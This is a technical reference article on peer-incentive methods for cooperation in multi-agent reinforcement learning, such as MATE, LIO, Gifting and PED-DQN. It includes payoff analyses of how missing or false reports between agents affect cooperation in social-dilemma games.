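# Peer-incentive cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning when reports are missing or dishonest

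## Peer incentives and the ways a report can fail

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. When each agent has its own reward, one agent's gain can be the others' loss, and agents that learn separately often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off. One remedy is peer incentives, in which an agent sends a neighbour a small reward or penalty that the neighbour's learning algorithm treats as if it came from the environment. Such schemes can turn selfish learners into cooperators, but most of them assume the messages are reliable. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) observed in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* that earlier mechanisms assume a flawless communication channel. A report (any message in which an agent rates another's behaviour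 or states how well it is doing itself) can also be unsent, ignored or false.

### Why separate learners defect

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, which is its only information about whether its actions are good or bad. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent learns by adjusting this policy to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones discounted: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below 1. Policy-gradient methods, which Phan and colleagues use, adjust the policy directly. After an episode, the algorithm compares the return that followed each action with a baseline, the return the agent expected, and changes the policy in proportion to the difference. Actions followed by a return above the baseline become more likely, and those followed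 by a return below it become less likely.

A naive learner runs this procedure on its own environmental reward alone. It treats the other agents as part of the environment, which is how Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) describe selfish training in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. But as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, each agent's improvement changes the environment that all the others are learning about. A naive learner adapts to what its peers do now without accounting for how its own behavior will affect what they learn next.

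The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the result. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

By convention, R = −1 is each agent's payoff when both cooperate, and P = −2 is each agent's payoff when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 0 and the cooperator gets S = −3. Suppose B cooperates with probability q. A can expect 2q − 3 from cooperating and 2q − 2 from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for every q, so A's updates push towards defection throughout B's learning, and B's updates do the same. They end up with −2 each, although they could have had −1 each by cooperating. This is a social dilemma,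 in which each agent does better by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if all do so. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) divides the incentive to defect into greed (T is greater than R) and fear (P is greater than S), and both are present here. Defecting raises A's payoff by 1 and lowers B's by 2, but A's reward doesn't include B's loss.

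Playing the game repeatedly should make cooperation easier, since players can answer defection with defection, but it does not guarantee it. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, while the endlessly repeated game has infinitely many equilibria. One well-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium, though, and Lerer and Peysakhovich show that learners can be drawn to it more strongly than to the cooperative equilibria, even when they remember the previous round. Phan and colleagues let naive learners play 150 rounds per episode with the previous round's moves in view. The learners converged on mutual defection, for a joint score of −4 a round, which is worse than the average of −3 that two players would get by tossing coins.

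### Rewarding a peer

Reward shaping means adding to an agent's reward to change what it learns. A human designer usually chooses the additions, but with a peer incentive, another learning agent supplies them. The shaped reward is the sum of the environment's reward and the peer incentives, which can be negative. It replaces the environment's reward in the agent's training data, while the learning algorithm does not change.

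In a crude scheme for the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player sends the other a token (the amount of reward that one message carries) after every round. The token is 1.5 if the other player cooperated and 0 if it defected. If B cooperated, A's shaped reward is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If B defected, it is −1.5 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. Cooperating now earns A 0.5 more whatever B does, so the same algorithm that learned to defect will learn to cooperate. Any token above 1 would have the same effect.

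Published schemes have to be more sophisticated than this, because actions outside a two-by-two game are not labelled as cooperative. In MATE, the scheme of Phan and colleagues, agents send tokens according to how their own situation is changing, and in PED-DQN, agents send one another evaluations.

### Coin and Harvest

Much of the experimental evidence comes from two grid worlds. In Phan and colleagues' version of Coin, two or four agents of different colours move around a small grid that holds one coin at a time. Any agent that takes the coin gains 1. If the coin matches another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. A new coin of random colour then appears somewhere else. Each agent sees the whole grid, can tell whether a coin is its own colour, and can send messages to every other agent.

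The two-player version of Coin is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the players take one coin per step and split contested coins evenly, two who stick to their own colour average R = 0.5 each, and two who grab everything average P = 0. A grabber facing a restrained player averages T = 0.75 and leaves the other with S = −0.25. (Altmann and colleagues give T as 1.5 and S as −0.5, which leaves out the one-half chance of each colour, but the order of the four payoffs is the same.) Grabbing everything does more harm with four players, because a coin taken without regard to colour belongs to someone else three times in four and so is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 to the group on average. Phan and colleagues found that naive learners did about as well as random movers with two players and significantly worse with four, as one would expect of agents that have learned to collect coins quickly and ignore their colour.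 *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise reports that independent training in Coin leads to mutually harmful selfishness. Scores can't be compared across papers, because the rules vary. For instance, *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a reward of only 0.2 for a coin of another colour, and *D3C* (2020) has coins of both types appear at random over a 500-step episode.

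Harvest comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Agents gather apples, and an empty spot regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it: 0.1 per step with more than four, 0.05 with three or four, 0.01 with one or two, and zero with none. A patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from play for 25 steps, which doesn't directly change either agent's reward. Phan and colleagues run the game with six or twelve agents, subtract 0.01 from each agent's reward at every step, and let MATE agents exchange messages only with neighbours inside a seven-by-seven field of view.

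Researchers use five measures of cooperation in these games. Efficiency is the sum of all agents' environmental rewards, excluding peer incentives. The own-coin rate, used only in Coin, is the share of collected coins that matched their collector's colour. Equality, sustainability and peace are used in Harvest. Equality is 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣᵢRᵢ), where Rᵢ is agent i's total reward and N is the number of agents. It equals 1 when all agents have earned the same. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards, so a late average means that the apples lasted. Peace is the average number of agents not in a time-out.

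None of these measures is enough alone. As independent learners in Perolat and colleagues' experiments got better at picking apples, their harvest per episode fell, at its lowest, to less than half of what they had gathered when moving at random. Efficiency and sustainability then recovered, but only because the agents had learned to shoot each other, which kept the number of pickers down, and peace fell steadily as they did so. In a two-agent Harvest that Altmann and colleagues measured, mutual restraint earned each agent about 0.3. When one agent stunned the other and harvested alone, it earned about 0.9 and its victim about −0.01. The exploitative outcome has the higher efficiency, 0.89 against 0.6, but the equality score, roughly 0.49 against 1, reveals the exploitation.

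### How a report fails

The table below uses the earlier crude scheme, in which B should send A a token of 1.5 whenever A cooperates. The last column is the reward A learns from when it cooperates minus the reward it learns from when it defects. If this difference is negative, A learns to defect.

| Failure | Example | Lead of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | B sends every token and A learns from it | +0.5 |
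| Silent agent | B never sends a token | −1 |
| Lost message | B sends every token and half of them vanish on the way | −0.25 |
| Recipient ignores ratings | Every token arrives and A learns from its environmental reward alone | −1 |
| False rating | B sends the token when A defects and withholds it when A cooperates | −2.5 |
| False or mismatched amount | B sends 0.5 in place of 1.5 | −0.5 |

A missing report is one that never takes effect, because the sender stays silent, the message is lost or the receiver ignores it. At worst, missing reports leave A where it was without the scheme. If a fraction p of the tokens is lost, the lead is 0.5 − 1.5p, so this scheme works until a third of them are gone. A false report is one that differs from what the protocol would have the agent send, given what it experienced. It can do more damage than silence because it can add to the existing temptation.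 Silence, ignoring and lying are also protocol deviations, which are departures by an agent from the rules for sending, answering or learning from reports. A lost message is not a deviation, since both agents followed the rules.

Even honest agents can send tokens of the wrong size. Phan and colleagues point out that if agents value the same event differently, a token that is generous on one agent's scale may be negligible on another's. They also warn that an agent that sends larger tokens than its peers has more influence over what others learn, which they call "bribery". To address these problems, *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) has the agents agree on token values through a decentralised consensus procedure.

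Two-phase schemes such as MATE, in which an agent sends a request and its neighbour answers with a response, can fail in more ways. Either message can fail when it is sent or received, and if the request is lost, the neighbour sends no response.

Most of these failures can be accidental or strategic. A response may be missing because the channel dropped it or because the agent withheld it. An agent may falsely report that things are going well because its sensors are noisy, because its estimates of future reward are still poor early in training, or because the false report benefits it. Here, a failure is strategic if it raises the agent's own environmental reward, even if the agent did not plan it. Learning can then reinforce the behaviour, or the agent's designer may have a reason to favour it.

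A's learning algorithm cannot distinguish the two causes, since it receives only a number or no number. Random loss removes rewards and penalties alike, weakening the scheme evenly, whereas a selfish agent would keep the rewards and discard the penalties. Because of this concern, Phan and colleagues tested deviations that let an agent escape its peers' penalties. They programmed those deviations into the agent, so the tests show what happens when an agent deviates, but not whether an agent would learn to deviate by itself.

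### Learning signals and payoffs

Whether a deviation benefits the agent depends on what a token is. In most of these schemes a token is not wealth, because sending one does not reduce the sender's reward and the recipient cannot spend it. Phan and colleagues acknowledge the first point for MATE and many other schemes. The zero-sum version of Gifting, an earlier scheme, is one exception. In the crude scheme, two steady cooperators each learn from a shaped reward of +0.5 a round, but their reward from the game itself is still −1.

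So an agent can refuse to learn from tokens and give up nothing of value. Suppose A ignores B's tokens and always defects, but still sends B 1.5 for cooperating. B keeps cooperating because its shaped reward is −1.5 if it cooperates and −2 if it defects. A's payoff is 0 a round and B's is −3, even though A has not lied. If tokens were real money, this would fail, because A would pay 1.5 a round and end up with −1.5, worse than the −1 it gets from mutual cooperation.

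Sending a false token also has no immediate effect on the sender's payoff. It can raise that payoff later only by changing the recipient's behaviour in a way that benefits the sender. B's false ratings in the table teach A to defect, which lowers B's payoff by 2 a round, so a selfish B would do better to rate A honestly. Coin offers more scope for profitable lying, because an agent can reward its neighbours for avoiding every coin, including those of their own colour. If they learn from these rewards, the agent can collect coins without competition.

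## How peer reports are turned into rewards

When actions aren't labelled as cooperation or defection, as in Coin and Harvest, a scheme needs rules for when agents send a message, what number it contains and how the recipient uses it. In Gifting, agents learn by trial and error when to send a reward. In LIO, each agent learns which of the other agents' actions to reward. In MATE and PED-DQN, agents report how well they are doing themselves.

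### Gifting

*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) made sending a reward one more action that an agent can choose. Ten agents play Harvest, where each can move, fire a beam that puts others in a time-out, or fire a "gifting beam" of the same range. The agents within that range split a reward of 1 equally, so two recipients would get 0.5 each, and they add their shares to their environmental rewards. A recipient can't tell who sent the reward, because the agents look alike and do not see one another's actions.

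Lupu and Precup tested three rules for where a gift's reward comes from. Under the zero-sum rule, the sender loses what it gives, so gifts transfer reward without adding any. Under the fixed-budget rule, each agent starts an episode with 40 units that it can only give away, and it can give without losing any of its own reward until they run out. Under the replenishable-budget rule, the allowance starts at zero and grows by 1 for every two apples the agent picks. Gifts received don't increase the allowance, so agents can't inflate each other's budgets.

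Each agent has to learn whether and when giving increases its return. It does this with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from every available action. Giving mostly made no difference under the two budget rules, where agents overharvested between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500, just like agents that could not give. The harvest of zero-sum agents dipped only briefly and peaked around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

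Lupu and Precup attribute the zero-sum rule's success mainly to tagging, not generosity. Agents act at random early in training, so they often give by accident, and under the zero-sum rule they lose reward each time. They can avoid this loss by tagging whoever stands in front of them. Zero-sum agents therefore learned to aim early and could reduce the number of pickers as soon as apples became scarce. There is also some evidence that gifts encouraged restraint, because with both beams switched off, agents trained under the zero-sum rule became greedy pickers more slowly than the others. But giving faded under every rule, because each agent does better by accepting gifts and sending none, which makes gifting itself a social dilemma.

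Temporary gifts may be enough to establish cooperation in *Stag Hunt*. Players do best by hunting together but badly by hunting alone, so cautious learners often settle for foraging. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), agents that gave to each other early in training risked less when they tried hunting, and they learned to hunt together. Cooperation can continue after the gifts stop because nobody gains by abandoning a joint hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can gain by defecting, Phan and colleagues found that agents with zero-sum or replenishable gifts ended in mutual defection.

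### LIO

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that ordinary reinforcement learning is badly suited to discovering the value of a gift. In their two-player Escape Room, one agent must pull a lever, which loses it 1 point of reward, before the other can leave through a door and collect 10. The agent at the door would gain far more than it lost by giving the other 2 points to pull the lever. But the gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after many learning updates, usually spread over many episodes. The algorithm credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, so it counts the giver's loss but not the later benefit.

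Their alternative, LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), gives each agent an incentive function separate from its policy. This is a neural network that takes the agent's own observation and the actions that all the others have just chosen, and outputs a reward for each of them. The reward lies between 0 and a ceiling, which Yang and colleagues set at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in their other games. Recipient j learns from the sum

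r̂ⱼ = rⱼ + Σᵢ rᵢ→ⱼ,

where rⱼ is its environmental reward and rᵢ→ⱼ is what agent i sends it. Training repeats four steps.

1. The agents play an episode and hand out rewards.
2. Each recipient updates its policy using its summed reward.
3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own environmental return in the second episode, minus a weighted cost for the rewards it handed out in the first.

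The last step is where LIO differs from Gifting. If ηᵢ stands for the parameters of i's incentive function and θ̂ⱼ for those of j's updated policy, the effect of ηᵢ on i's expected return Jᵢ is

∇Jᵢ(ηᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ηᵢ)ᵀ ∇Jᵢ(θ̂ⱼ).

The giver works out how a slightly different reward would have changed the recipient's policy, and then how that change would have affected the giver's own return. The cost of giving enters only this calculation and isn't used to train the giver's policy.

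In the Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best possible joint return, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three. Agents that could give rewards only as an action solved the game only sometimes. In Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, one LIO agent cleaned while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. This division of labor is efficient, but the cleaner gets most of its reward from its partner and very little from the environment.

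An agent's incentive function is meant to benefit that agent, so the group gains only when their interests coincide. Two LIO agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma converge to mutual cooperation. When Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner that could receive rewards but not send them, the LIO agent defected while rewarding its partner for cooperating. Their joint score settled near −3, the sum of 0 for the exploiter and −3 for the exploited. Phan and colleagues saw a similar result in two-player Coin, even though both agents used LIO. LIO came second in efficiency among the methods they trained, but its low own-coin rate indicated that one agent was collecting most of the coins and rewarding the other for going elsewhere.

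The recipient of a gift or a LIO reward cannot refuse it or send back a penalty. Yang and colleagues leave to future work both letting agents choose which rewards to accept and stopping an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others.

### MATE

*Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2022) introduces MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange). An agent whose situation is improving sends its neighbours a token as thanks, and each neighbour replies with a reward or a penalty depending on how well it is doing itself, so no agent has to judge what another agent did.

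Each agent first tests its own situation. Phan and colleagues offer two versions of the test. The reward-based version compares a reward with the average of those the agent has received so far:

MI(r) = r − r̄.

MI stands for monotonic improvement. The TD-based version uses the temporal-difference residual, or TD residual, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value now expected, minus the value expected before:

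MI(r) = r + γV(now) − V(before).

V is the agent's learned estimate of its future return. In both versions, the agent passes if MI is zero or more. Zero counts as a pass so that agents doing steadily well keep encouraging each other.

The reward-based and TD-based tests can give different results when a step changes an agent's expected return but gives it no reward. Suppose an agent expects a return of 3, but a neighbour picks the apples it was heading for, so it now expects only 2. Its reward for the step is 0. With γ = 0.95, the TD residual is 0 + 0.95 × 2 − 3 = −1.1, so the agent fails the TD-based test. It would pass the reward-based test if its average reward so far were 0.

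After the test, the agents exchange messages in two phases. An agent whose environmental reward passes the test sends every neighbour a request, a token of fixed size x. Each neighbour then repeats the test with the token added to its own environmental reward. If it passes, it accepts the request and sends back +x, but if it still fails, it rejects the request and sends back −x. In the example above, a request with x = 1 would leave the agent that failed the test at −0.1, so it would reject the request.

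Finally, each agent computes its shaped reward from the requests xⱼ and responses yⱼ that it received from its neighbours j:

r̂ = r + max(xⱼ) + min(yⱼ).

Each term is zero if the agent received no message of that type. The highest value is r + 2x, when the agent receives at least one request and all its neighbours accept the request it sent. The lowest is r − x, when it receives no requests and at least one neighbour rejects the request it sent.

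MATE resembles tit-for-tat, but uses rewards instead of actions. An agent starts by sending a reward and can penalize harm immediately. It doesn't hold earlier rejections against other agents because it keeps no record of them. Unlike tit-for-tat, MATE doesn't require actions to be labeled or agents to see what the others did.

How large should the token be? In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators who pass their tests thank each other and accept, for R + 2x each. A lone defector sends a request that its victim rejects, so it gets T − x, while the victim keeps the token and gets S + x. Two defectors get P if neither passes the test. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting against a cooperator if R + 2x ≥ T − x, and against a defector if S + x ≥ P. These two inequalities give the condition that Altmann and colleagues state for MATE:

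x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3).

With the payoffs used so far (R = −1, S = −3, T = 0, P = −2), the token must be at least 1. If it is exactly 1, an agent facing a cooperator earns 1 by cooperating and −1 by defecting, while an agent facing a defector earns −2 either way.

### One step with three agents

Suppose three agents play Coin with a token of 1 and use the reward-based test, and each has an average reward of 0 so far. Agent 1 takes a coin of agent 2's colour. The environmental rewards are 1 for agent 1, −2 for agent 2 and 0 for agent 3, which was not near the coin.

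Agents 1 and 3 pass the test, so they send requests to everyone else. Agent 2 fails and sends none. Agents 1 and 3 accept each other's requests. Agent 2 receives a token from each of them, but −2 + 1 is still below its average, so it rejects both.

| Agent | Environmental reward | Largest request received | Smallest response received | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, took the coin | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
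| 2, owned the coin | −2 | 1 | none | −1 |
| 3, bystander | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If agent 1 had left the coin alone, all three agents would have received 0 from the environment. They would then have sent requests and accepted them, giving each a shaped reward of 2. Agent 1 therefore loses 1 by taking the coin, whereas without MATE it would have gained 1.

Agent 3 loses 2 even though it didn't cause agent 2's bad step. Agent 2's response reflects that bad step, whoever caused it, so every agent that sent a request gets the same penalty. Over many episodes this should do limited damage, because agent 3's penalties are unrelated to its actions and roughly average out across them, while agent 1's penalties follow its own thefts and don't average out. But agent 3 has to learn from a noisier reward, and the more neighbours an agent has, the more often it will be penalised for bad steps it didn't cause.

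Phan and colleagues chose the minimum response so that approval from most neighbours can't cancel out one neighbour's rejection. They worry that isolated dissatisfaction, if tolerated, will spread and undermine cooperation. In the example, agent 2's rejection counts in full although agent 3 accepted, whereas a sum of the two responses would be 0. Sums would still work in this example. If agents added up all their requests and responses, agent 1 would get 2 for taking the coin and 4 for leaving it, which favours leaving it even more clearly than the minimum does. Sums go wrong when an action pleases several neighbours at the expense of one, because the approvals can then outweigh the rejection.

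The size of the rewards is a stronger reason to use the maximum and minimum instead of a sum. With twelve agents and a token of 1, a sum could add as much as 22 to an agent's reward in a game where an apple is worth 1. The maximum and minimum together never add more than 2. Phan and colleagues note that this bound weakens the incentive to be "lazy", meaning to collect tokens just for doing no harm. It also reduces what an agent gains by learning from the rewards while ignoring the penalties.

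The 2022 paper's pseudocode doesn't quite match its formula. It starts the response term at 0 and then takes the minimum, so an acceptance could never raise an agent's reward. In the example, agent 1 would then get 1 whether it took the coin or left it, so MATE would provide no incentive to leave the coin. The formula and the stated upper bound of r + 2x both require that acceptances can raise the reward.

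MATE's success depends heavily on which test the agents use. Phan and colleagues ran each method 20 times with a token of 1. With the TD-based test, MATE tied with LIO for the highest efficiency in the Prisoner's Dilemma and had the highest efficiency and own-coin rate in both versions of Coin. With six agents in Harvest, it did no better than naive learners, which already performed well. With twelve agents, it scored highest on efficiency, equality and sustainability and maintained its performance, while LIO, Gifting and naive learning improved at first and then declined. With the reward-based test, MATE ended in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its own-coin rate in Coin was about the same as that of agents moving at random.

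Phan and colleagues blame the reward-based test's short horizon, but another reason may be that the test compares each step's reward with the agent's average. Two players who have settled into mutual defection get exactly their average reward, so they pass the test and reward each other for defecting. The tokens then raise the average, because it includes earlier shaped rewards. A raised average can also stop cooperators from sending requests. After a step in which all three Coin players leave the coin and earn 2 each from tokens, their averages are above 0, so a plain reward of 0 fails the next test and nobody sends a request. The TD-based test can have the same problem, because MATE trains V on shaped rewards and V can come to include expected tokens.

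### PED-DQN

*Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations* (Hostallero, Kim and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced a scheme that keeps such expectations out of the ratings. In PED-DQN (Peer Evaluation-based Dual DQN), each agent has two networks. The Mission network learns from the environmental reward alone and produces ratings for other agents. The Action network learns from the shaped reward and chooses the agent's actions.

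After every step, agent k computes its TD residual with its Mission network,

zₖ = rₖ + γQₖ(next situation, next action) − Qₖ(situation, action),

where Q is the return the network expects from an action in a given situation. A positive zₖ means that the step went better than k expected, given what k itself did. Agent k broadcasts this number to its peers, by default all the other agents. Each recipient a takes the mean of the ratings it receives, Zₐ, and learns from

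r̂ₐ = rₐ + βZₐ.

The weight β sets how much peer reports count in an agent's reward. At β = 0, the agent is a naive learner. Each recipient gets a number of any size, positive or negative, with no threshold to pass. The exchange has only one phase, so the recipient sends no reply. During an initial warm-up period, the Action network uses only environmental rewards, which gives the Mission networks time to learn to make sensible predictions.

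Hostallero and colleagues showed the effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Original: 2 cooperates | Original: 2 defects | Reshaped: 2 cooperates | Reshaped: 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3.11, 3.13 | 0.10, 1.13 |
| 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.11, 0.13 | −1.90, −1.87 |

In the original game, agent 1 gains 1 by defecting, whatever agent 2 does. In the reshaped game it loses 2, because the reshaping lowers its reward for defecting by about 2.9 and raises its reward for cooperating by about 0.1. These numbers would make sense if agent 2 has learned to expect agent 1 to cooperate almost always. Cooperation is then barely better for agent 2 than it expects, while defection is much worse. The difference between agent 2's ratings of the two actions is 3, exactly the harm that agent 1's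 defection does to it, so agent 1 weighs its own gain of 1 against agent 2's loss of 3.

Good behaviour thus earns almost nothing once everyone expects it. In a pursuit game, Hostallero and colleagues saw the ratings shrink towards zero during training, which brought the shaped rewards back towards the environmental ones. MATE's formula, by contrast, can add 2x at every step as long as agents keep passing their tests. Hostallero and colleagues have no proof that PED-DQN converges, but they offer the shrinking ratings as empirical evidence.

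They also tested whether the separate Mission network was necessary by training agents with a single network for both jobs. These agents' ratings depended on the ratings they had received, so an early misjudgement could keep circulating. In a version of the pursuit game where agents do best either by hunting prey or by saving energy, the single-network agents learned to save their own energy, while the full PED-DQN agents learned to hunt. In a resource-sharing game, the single-network agents cooperated somewhat but did worse than the full version. Another variant sent raw rewards instead of TD residuals, and its performance in the resource-sharing game declined after the first quarter of training. Passing a gem in this game lowers both parties' reward by 1. Hostallero and colleagues explain that raw rewards amplify this immediate loss, while a TD residual also reflects later benefits.

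PED-DQN's weakness is that it averages peer ratings, so a harmed agent's penalty shrinks as unaffected agents join. In the earlier example with three Coin players, with β = 1 and no expectations of gain or loss, the ratings are 1, −2 and 0. Agent 1 averages −2 and 0 and gets 1 − 1 = 0 for taking the coin, the same as for leaving it. With a fourth agent that also sends 0, the average penalty falls to two-thirds and agent 1 gets a third of a point for taking the coin, even though this lowers the group's total reward by 1. Deterring agent 1 would then need β above 1.5. In MATE, the fourth agent would make no difference, because MATE uses the minimum, which the extra 0 doesn't change.

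Hostallero and colleagues recognise that ratings from too many peers become diluted and hard to connect to one agent's actions, so they suggest limiting peers to agents within view. In the resource-sharing game, with eight agents in a circle, exchanging ratings with both immediate neighbours worked better than with only the left neighbour or with neighbours up to two places away. They also tried values of β up to 1.5 in this game and found that small values did worse and values above 1 brought no significant improvement.

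### Messages and what they reveal

| Scheme | What a message carries | What the sender needs | How the recipient combines messages | Messages per agent per step, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifting | A share of a fixed reward | Its own observation | Sum | 2(N − 1) |
| LIO | A reward from 0 to a ceiling | Its own observation and everyone else's actions | Sum | 2(N − 1) |
| MATE | A fixed token, then plus or minus that token | Its own reward, and past rewards or a value estimate | Largest request plus smallest response | 4(N − 1) |
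| PED-DQN | A TD residual of any size | Its own reward and value estimates | Mean, weighted by β | 2(N − 1) |

The last column counts messages sent and received in a group of N agents. Phan and colleagues give the figures for Gifting, LIO and MATE, and the PED-DQN figure follows from each agent sending one rating to every peer. MATE's second phase doubles the maximum, but agents that fail the test send no requests, so the actual number varies. In the three-agent example, the theft leads to four requests and four responses, while leaving the coin leads to six of each. PED-DQN agents would send six ratings in either case. MATE sends even fewer messages in Harvest, where agents have a limited field of view.

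The count leaves out most of what LIO agents have to know. To train its incentive function, an agent must work out how a reward would change another agent's policy. In the basic version, it has direct access to the others' policy parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues built a decentralised version in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their behaviour. This version solved the two- and three-player Escape Room but learned more slowly. It still needs every other agent's observations, actions and rewards, which a self-interested agent may have good reason to hide.

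MATE agents disclose much less. Phan and colleagues point out that a fixed token does not directly reveal an agent's reward or value estimates. However, other agents can still infer a range for its MI from its messages. A neighbour that sends a request has an MI of at least zero, one that accepts a request without sending its own has an MI between −x and zero, and one that rejects a request has an MI below −x. A PED-DQN rating reveals more because it contains the exact size of the surprise, although the recipient can't tell how much of it came from the latest reward and how much from changed expectations.

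Some successors to MATE give up part of this privacy so that incentives can adjust to the game. In *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, by Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, agents share their improvement signals. In DRIVE, by Altmann and colleagues, the sender includes its actual reward in a request, and the neighbour responds with its average reward minus that number. The sender can add its reward back and recover the neighbour's average exactly.

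In MATE, an agent sends no request when it fails the test on its environmental reward, so its neighbours can take a missing request as a sign that its step went badly. They would draw the same conclusion if the agent passed the test but its request was lost.

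## Payoff analysis of withheld, ignored and false reports

The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma is small enough to work out how each missing or false message affects both players' incentives. Except where a paper is credited, the calculations below are original to this reference and derived from the published rules of MATE, PED-DQN and DRIVE. They use the payoffs R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2, and a token of x = 1 unless another value is given.

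### How each message supports cooperation

This analysis starts from the MATE payoffs given earlier, which are R + 2x for each of two cooperators, T − x for an exploiter, S + x for its victim and P for each of two defectors. These payoffs hold if an agent passes its test when both agents cooperate or when it exploits the other, and fails when both defect or when the other exploits it. The victim must still fail with the exploiter's token added, so that it rejects the request.

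Suppose A and B both follow the protocol. Call B's shaped reward for cooperating, minus its shaped reward for defecting, B's lead. While A cooperates, B's lead is

(R + 2x) − (T − x) = 3x − (T − R).

Each x comes from a different message. By cooperating, B gets A's request and A's acceptance and avoids A's rejection. Together these have to outweigh greed, T − R. While A defects, B's lead is

(S + x) − P = x − (P − S).

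The single x is the request that A sends after exploiting B. No other message helps, because B fails its test whether it cooperates or defects and therefore sends no request for A to answer.

Cooperation is a best reply to either action if neither lead is negative. This is the threshold of Altmann and colleagues given earlier, x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3). Offsetting greed alone would take a token of 1/3 here, but offsetting fear takes a token of 1. With x = 1, B's lead is 2 if A cooperates and 0 if A defects. B's protection against exploitation therefore has no margin, and it depends on A sending a message while exploiting B.

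The condition sets no upper limit on the token, but a token can also be too large. If it brings the victim up to what it expected, the victim accepts the request and the exploiter gets T + x. In the earlier example, agent 1 takes agent 2's coin while agent 3 stands by. With a token of 2, agent 2 tests −2 + 2 = 0 and accepts. Agent 1 then gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 for taking the coin and 4 for leaving it, so it again gains 1 by taking the coin, as it did without tokens. This may partly explain why Phan and colleagues often saw a single agent in Coin "bribe" the others to move elsewhere when tokens were above 1.

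### Withheld and ignored messages

Phan and colleagues programmed three deviations into MATE agents. In *Complete*, an agent sends nothing and learns from its environmental reward alone. In *Request*, it sends no requests, so it receives no responses, but it still answers its neighbours and learns from their requests. In *Response*, it sends everything the protocol requires but ignores the responses it receives. The table adds two cases, an agent that sends no responses and an agent that sends every message correctly but learns from none. A's shaped reward comes first in each cell, and B always follows the protocol.

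| A's conduct | Both cooperate | Only A defects | Only B defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the protocol | 1, 1 | −1, −2 | −2, −1 | −2, −2 |
| Leaves it entirely (*Complete*) | −1, −1 | 0, −3 | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Sends no requests (*Request*) | 0, 0 | 0, −3 | −2, −1 | −2, −2 |
| Sends no responses | 1, 0 | −1, −2 | −2, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Ignores responses (*Response*) | 0, 1 | 0, −2 | −2, −1 | −2, −2 |
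| Ignores all tokens | −1, 1 | 0, −2 | −3, −1 | −2, −2 |

If A leaves the protocol, the original dilemma returns for both players. B still sends requests, but A neither answers them nor sends its own. If both then learn to defect, A is worse off than if it had stayed and cooperated.

If A sends no requests, it avoids B's rejection when it exploits B but loses B's acceptance when both cooperate. With a token of 1, A's rewards favor neither action, since it gets 0 from either one while B cooperates and −2 from either one while B defects. When A exploits B, B receives no token and gets −3, although it could have had −2 by defecting. Cooperating therefore earns B 1 more than defecting while A cooperates, and 1 less while A defects. If A cooperates in a fraction q of rounds, cooperating earns B an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 more than defecting, so B learns to cooperate only if A cooperates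 more than half the time.

Phan and colleagues note that an agent that ignores responses has the same shaped reward as one that sends no requests. It is therefore equally indifferent, but B still receives every message it should, and B's leads stay at 2 and 0. Of the three deviations that Phan and colleagues programmed, ignoring responses should therefore damage cooperation the least, and leaving the protocol should damage it the most. A token slightly above 1 would even make the agent that ignores responses cooperate, because B's requests alone would then outweigh greed and fear.

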